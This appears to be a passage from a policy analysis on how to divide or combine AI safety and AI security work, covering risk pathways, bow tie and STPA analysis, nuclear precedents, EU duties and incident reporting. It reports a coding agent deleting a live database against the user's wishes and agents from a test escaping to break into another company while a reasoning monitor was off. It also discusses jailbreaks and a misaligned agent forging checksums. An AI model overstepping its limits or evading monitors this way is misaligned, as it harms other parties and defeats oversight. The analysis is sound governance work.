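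A specialist who treated this as a misuse problem might concentrate on the attacker. If better policing halved the chance that a leak led to an attack, the overall chance would fall to 1.5 percent. Protecting the security budget, which does not involve the attacker, would do more, lowering it to 1 percent. Doing both would lower it to 0.5 percent. The company's directors could protect the budget, or competition authorities could let rivals agree on a minimum standard of security.

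*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps similar pathways for six risks, each running from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI tool with dangerous abilities, the event is the release of an organism, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Developers can act early by limiting what the tool can do, and public health officials can act later to contain an outbreak. Chin avoided the usual term "threat modelling" because it implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none.

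Chin also described each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether people or AI systems act, and whether one agent or many are involved. These descriptions still reflect the old categories. Chin classified biological, chemical and nuclear risks as intentional, and the biological pathway depends on a malicious person, so it leaves out accidents by well-meaning scientists. Chin also classified cyberattacks as intentional and the work of a single agent, but the attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, and nobody at OpenAI intended it.

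An analyst can fill these gaps by drawing another pathway, so they do not discredit the method. Chin acknowledged that each diagram shows only one scenario and gives no probabilities. Without probabilities, a reader cannot tell whether better policing or a larger security budget would reduce the risk more. Covering a danger properly could take dozens of diagrams, and somebody would have to update each one as AI systems changed. Some pathways also offer little to act on. In Chin's model of geopolitical risk, for example, almost any event could turn international tension into war.

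A pathway would have added little to the investigation of Elaine Herzberg's death, since the NTSB had already traced the causes from the software to Arizona's weak oversight. It might have helped OpenAI more in June 2026. The responders knew that agents had a message board and a route into the network. If they had mapped where that route could lead, they might have seen that other companies were at risk and stopped the test. This is easier to say in hindsight, but asking what an agent could reach next takes a responder only a few minutes.

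### Whether new categories create new boundaries

New categories can divide specialists as easily as old ones. In September 2026, a Chinese standards committee published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the framework distinguishes endogenous, application and derivative risks. Judging by their names, these arise inside a system, from its use, and from the wider effects of that use. An earlier Chinese classification that Chin summarised had only inherent and application risks.

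In the hospital case, the flaw in the dosing system would be an endogenous risk, and the doctors' failure to overrule it would be an application risk. If patients then stopped trusting hospitals, that would be a derivative risk. The scheme encourages an investigator to look at all three. But if separate ministries handled models, hospitals and public trust, each might wait for the others to act, as critics say accident and misuse specialists do. The framework also has separate provisions for AI agents, which could help officials deal with incidents like the one at Hugging Face or create another boundary for them to dispute.

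Grey and Segerie try to separate causes from types of harm. They list race dynamics, accidents and indifference apart from misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. This makes it easier to ask whether race dynamics or indifference make each of those risks worse.

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, sorted AI risks into five groups by impact and warned that a single incident often belongs to several. It advised officials to contain urgent, local harm quickly, monitor harm that builds up slowly, and test for irreversible harm before a system's release, whichever group the harm belongs to. Officials can choose among these responses without agreeing on the cause. In July 2025, for example, an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. The platform responded by separating development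 databases from live ones, which protects customers from a misaligned agent, an ordinary mistake or a careless user.

A classification does the least harm as a checklist. Analysts can use it to make sure they consider competition or indifference, and then decide whom to consult about the particular danger. It separates experts when an organisation gives each category its own budget and staff and makes nobody responsible for the links between categories.

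### Managing safety and security together

Qi and colleagues wanted to keep the words "safety" and "security" but require risk managers to consider both. In their framework, safety specialists protect the outside world from the system, and security specialists protect the system from attackers. An attack can break the system's protection and then harm people, so safety often depends on security.

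Safety researchers train a model to refuse requests for help with a crime, and security researchers defend that refusal against jailbreaking. Qi and colleagues recommended that testers state which kind of user they are imitating. A model might refuse nearly every plain request and still fail against someone who keeps trying.

The two professions can also disagree about how serious a failure is. Critics of jailbreaking research have pointed out that the bomb-making instructions a tricked model gives are often naive and impractical. A security specialist would still worry that the safeguard had failed, because the next model might give better instructions. Both views are reasonable, and a manager who heard only one would probably devote too little or too much effort to the problem.

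Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, argued for a sharper boundary between the two fields, which they compared to two ways of protecting a message. A checksum, a short number calculated from the text, can reveal changes caused by random noise, because the receiver repeats the calculation and notices if the numbers differ. But an attacker who changes the message can also calculate a new checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Lin and colleagues concluded that each field needs its own tools, and that clear definitions help funders and regulators choose between them.

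Their comparison works less well for a misaligned agent. An agent trying to get an altered message past the receiver could recalculate the checksum as easily as a human attacker could, so the sender would need the secret key and would have to keep it from the agent. Yet Lin and colleagues define safety problems as unintended and include misaligned objectives among them, which would seem to call for the checksum. The choice of tools should therefore depend on whether the cause of the failure can adapt to the defence, regardless of whether any person intended the harm.

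A jointly managed programme would have helped researchers who wanted to protect a self-driving car from both snow and vandals. It could have measured whether one protection weakened the other, which NSF's safety programme could not do.

### Where safety and security conflict

Safety researchers usually try to minimise a model's average error in ordinary use. If L(θ, x) is the loss of a model with settings θ in situation x, they choose θ to minimise the average of L(θ, x). Security researchers assume that an attacker can make some change δ to each situation and will choose the worst one, so they minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ), where the maximum is over all the changes the attacker could make.

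One way to do this is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples altered to fool it. Qi and colleagues note that this makes models harder to attack but can make them less accurate in ordinary use. Suppose two versions of a car's software read road signs as follows:

| Training | Unaltered signs read correctly | Altered signs read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 5% |
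| Adversarial | 90% | 60% |

If vandals have altered 1 percent of signs, the ordinary version reads about 97.1 percent of all signs correctly and the adversarially trained version about 89.7 percent. The adversarially trained version makes fewer mistakes overall only if vandals have altered more than about 13 percent of signs.

But vandals may choose the signs at the most dangerous junctions. If misreading an altered sign does more than about 14 times as much harm as misreading an unaltered one, adversarial training is better even when only 1 percent of signs are altered. To decide whether to use it, the developer needs both a road safety engineer, who can estimate how much harm ordinary mistakes do, and a security specialist, who can judge which signs an attacker would choose.

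Watermarks raise a similar problem. Developers can hide a statistical mark in AI-generated text so that software can recognise it later. The mark helps identify text from the many users who never try to remove it, but someone determined to spread disinformation can remove it by rewriting the text. Qi and colleagues warned that legislators may require watermarks to identify ordinary users' AI-generated text and expect them to stop deliberate disinformation as well.

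Remedies can also require different degrees of openness. As Lin and colleagues point out, publishing how a model works helps people find its faults but may also help attackers find its weaknesses. A company that combined the two departments would still have to decide how much to publish, but it would at least have someone who could weigh both effects.

A company worried mainly about lawsuits might do enough to prevent accidents but neglect determined attackers. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company with no safeguards could be liable for the harm its model caused. If the company had followed best practice and users had deliberately bypassed its safeguards, a court might decide that the company had not caused the harm. There is also no settled standard for defending language models against such users.

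### Analyses that start from the loss

Some engineering methods let analysts postpone the question of whether a fault or an attacker is to blame. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques that industries such as finance, aviation and nuclear power use to assess risks. It leaves out information security techniques, so it does not combine engineering and security methods, but two of the ten techniques could cover both faults and attackers.

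Bow tie analysis uses a diagram shaped like a bow tie, with an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. Analysts add measures that could stop each cause or limit each consequence. A theft and a software fault can appear on the same diagram, so everyone can see which measures help with both.

System-theoretic process analysis is more thorough. Analysts start from an unwanted event and work backwards, asking how each control might fail to have the desired effect. Leveson developed the method and later adapted it to security with William Young, which fits her view that losses from security breaches are accidents too.

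For OpenAI's cyber tests, the analysis might start with the possibility of an agent reaching another company's servers. One control was the staff's power to stop a test, but they might not use it, might use it too late, or might let testing restart too soon. In June the staff let the test continue, and testing resumed four days before the break-in. Another control, the monitor that reads a model's reasoning, was not running. An analyst could have found these weaknesses without knowing whether the eventual harm would come from a software fault, a hacker or a misaligned agent.

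The main drawback of these techniques is the expert time they require. Koessler and Schuett recommended bow tie analysis, which is simple, and endorsed the more demanding method less strongly. They also warned that these techniques would not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI, and that companies need procedures to make sure the results affect decisions. Without such procedures, OpenAI might have carried out a perfect analysis and still restarted its tests.

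Companies would also have to do the analysis early enough. In a survey of 51 experts that Koessler and Schuett cite, 98 percent agreed that companies trying to build AGI should assess risks before deploying a model, and 94 percent agreed that they should do so before training it. Most of the activity at Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so an assessment only before deployment would not have covered that model.

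Specialists have already built joint fields around some problems. Chin gives the example of biocybersecurity, which deals with biological and computer risks together. People with that training would be well placed to decide which laboratory instruments an AI system may operate without human approval. However, a new field can take years to train enough people, and it may become another silo with its own meetings and journals.

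### What nuclear regulators have combined

The nuclear industry has tried to coordinate safety and security without merging them. Since 2006 the International Atomic Energy Agency has called, in its basic safety principles, for plants to design safety and security measures together so that neither undermines the other. For instance, a locked door that delays a saboteur could also delay workers escaping a fire. The designer has to find a door that delays saboteurs but not workers, or add another exit.

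This gave designers and regulators a shared rule for conflicts inside a plant, but it did not produce a single community of experts or body of law. Separate conventions still cover nuclear safety and the physical protection of nuclear material. The agency called for closer cooperation in 2023, 17 years after it adopted the principle.

Like countries that guard nuclear plants, AI developers have good reason to keep some security details secret, such as how to break a model's safeguards. They could adopt the rule about conflicts without sharing all their information with both security engineers and alignment researchers. OpenAI, for example, could require the two groups to jointly approve restarting a test after an escape. That would slow some tests, and someone would need the authority to settle disagreements between the groups.

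### Duties under European law

The European Union has gone further in making developers examine causes together. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI covers four systemic risks, which Chin lists as cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The code defines risk modelling as specifying the pathways through which a model could cause such harm. Developers who adopt the code therefore agree to use a method from the research literature.

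Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under the timetable legislators adopted in 2024, this duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. This makes developers accountable for the pathways they can influence. A developer that examined only how terrorists might use a model, and not whether the model might escape its control, would not satisfy the code.

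A developer under these duties still cannot end a race between countries or make a tax office keep training its assessors. Chin concluded that many of the six risks are outside developers' control, and that work early in the pathway is necessary but not enough. The rules also take developers staff and time to follow, and a company could write long documents about pathways without changing what it builds.

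### Reporting harm whatever its cause

A reporting rule can ignore the categories. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or lost property. Under a rule using this definition, a company would have to report the harm even before anyone knew whether to call it misuse, misalignment or a mistake. Investigators could then look for causes of every kind, as the NTSB did in Arizona.

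Such a rule would cover the break-in at Hugging Face even though the model was only in development. It might not cover the German wiki, where agents left thousands of posts but apparently did little damage. It would not cover the agent that tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May 2026, which was an early warning of what happened two months later.

A reporting system needs to collect near misses as well as actual harm. But deciding what counts as a near miss requires some idea of what might have gone wrong, so the system still depends on the categories. OpenAI's framework lets any employee flag misaligned behaviour, which would include a model's failed attempt to escape. A government could require companies to report both serious harm from any cause and a short list of warning signs. Companies might then report thousands of harmless cases, and the regulator would need technical staff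 to find the important ones.

Few countries seem to have such a system. The World Internet Conference examined public information on 24 countries up to 31 August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment excludes military AI and would miss arrangements that governments keep secret. Still, it suggests that many governments would learn about an incident only if the company or a journalist told them.

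The World Internet Conference also recommended dividing responsibility according to who actually controls a model or its use, has the relevant information and is able to respond. This is close to owning a risk, though a party with control may still not be held accountable. In the Hugging Face incident, this approach would have made OpenAI responsible for stopping the agents and Hugging Face responsible for fixing the vulnerabilities in its platform.

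### Evaluators inside companies

Reports come after something has happened, but the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could notice problems earlier because they would work inside the companies. Someone who reviewed both security alerts and studies of models' behaviour might have connected the message board that one OpenAI team saw in May with the alarm in June.

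An evaluator who can see a problem but cannot stop a test could, like the NTSB, only make recommendations. The promises are voluntary, so each company can decide how much access and authority to give evaluators. A company might also choose agreeable evaluators or end the arrangement after a critical report. A public body could make this less likely by appointing the evaluators and receiving their reports directly.

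Each evaluator would be another person with access to secrets, whom a thief or a misaligned system could try to recruit. But evaluators would be especially useful if a company's leaders were planning to misuse its models, since employees and internal auditors answer to those leaders.

### Whether a merged body loses one of its subjects

Putting different specialists in one organisation can also lead one group to dominate. Qi and colleagues describe how an organisation focused mainly on attackers might reject a cheap safeguard because a determined attacker could get around it, even though it would prevent many accidents, and how one focused mainly on accidents might never test its safeguards against a serious attacker. Separate bodies at least ensure that someone is responsible for each concern.

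In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, fraud and the use of AI to help develop chemical or biological weapons. It also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

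In July 2025, the institute announced an international fund of about £15 million for alignment research, so security had not completely displaced work on misalignment. By Lin and colleagues' definitions, much of that research is safety work, despite the institute's new name. Accident and misuse specialists could evidently still work in the same organisation. The institute did drop bias, which AI ethics researchers study and which had never fitted easily into either group.

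A fund shows that the institute still supported alignment research, but not whether the subject's share of its staff and money rose or fell. Comparing the institute's budgets and publications before and after the change would be a fairer test. The institute also has no legal power to block a release, so even a perfect mix of specialists would not give it authority over these risks.

The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when its AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told the centre to work with companies through voluntary agreements and to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as those involving cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. Qi and colleagues mention an earlier disagreement about the institute's scope at a government advisory panel, where some speakers worried about a broad definition of AI safety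 and others thought the institute could not do its job without one.

An institute limited to demonstrable risks tends to focus on dangers that evaluators can already measure, such as a model's skill at hacking. Gradual disempowerment and a coup by a developer's own leaders are much harder to demonstrate in advance. A government that wants one institute to cover these too could reserve part of the institute's budget for dangers that don't yet have a standard test, and let outsiders check how the institute spends it.
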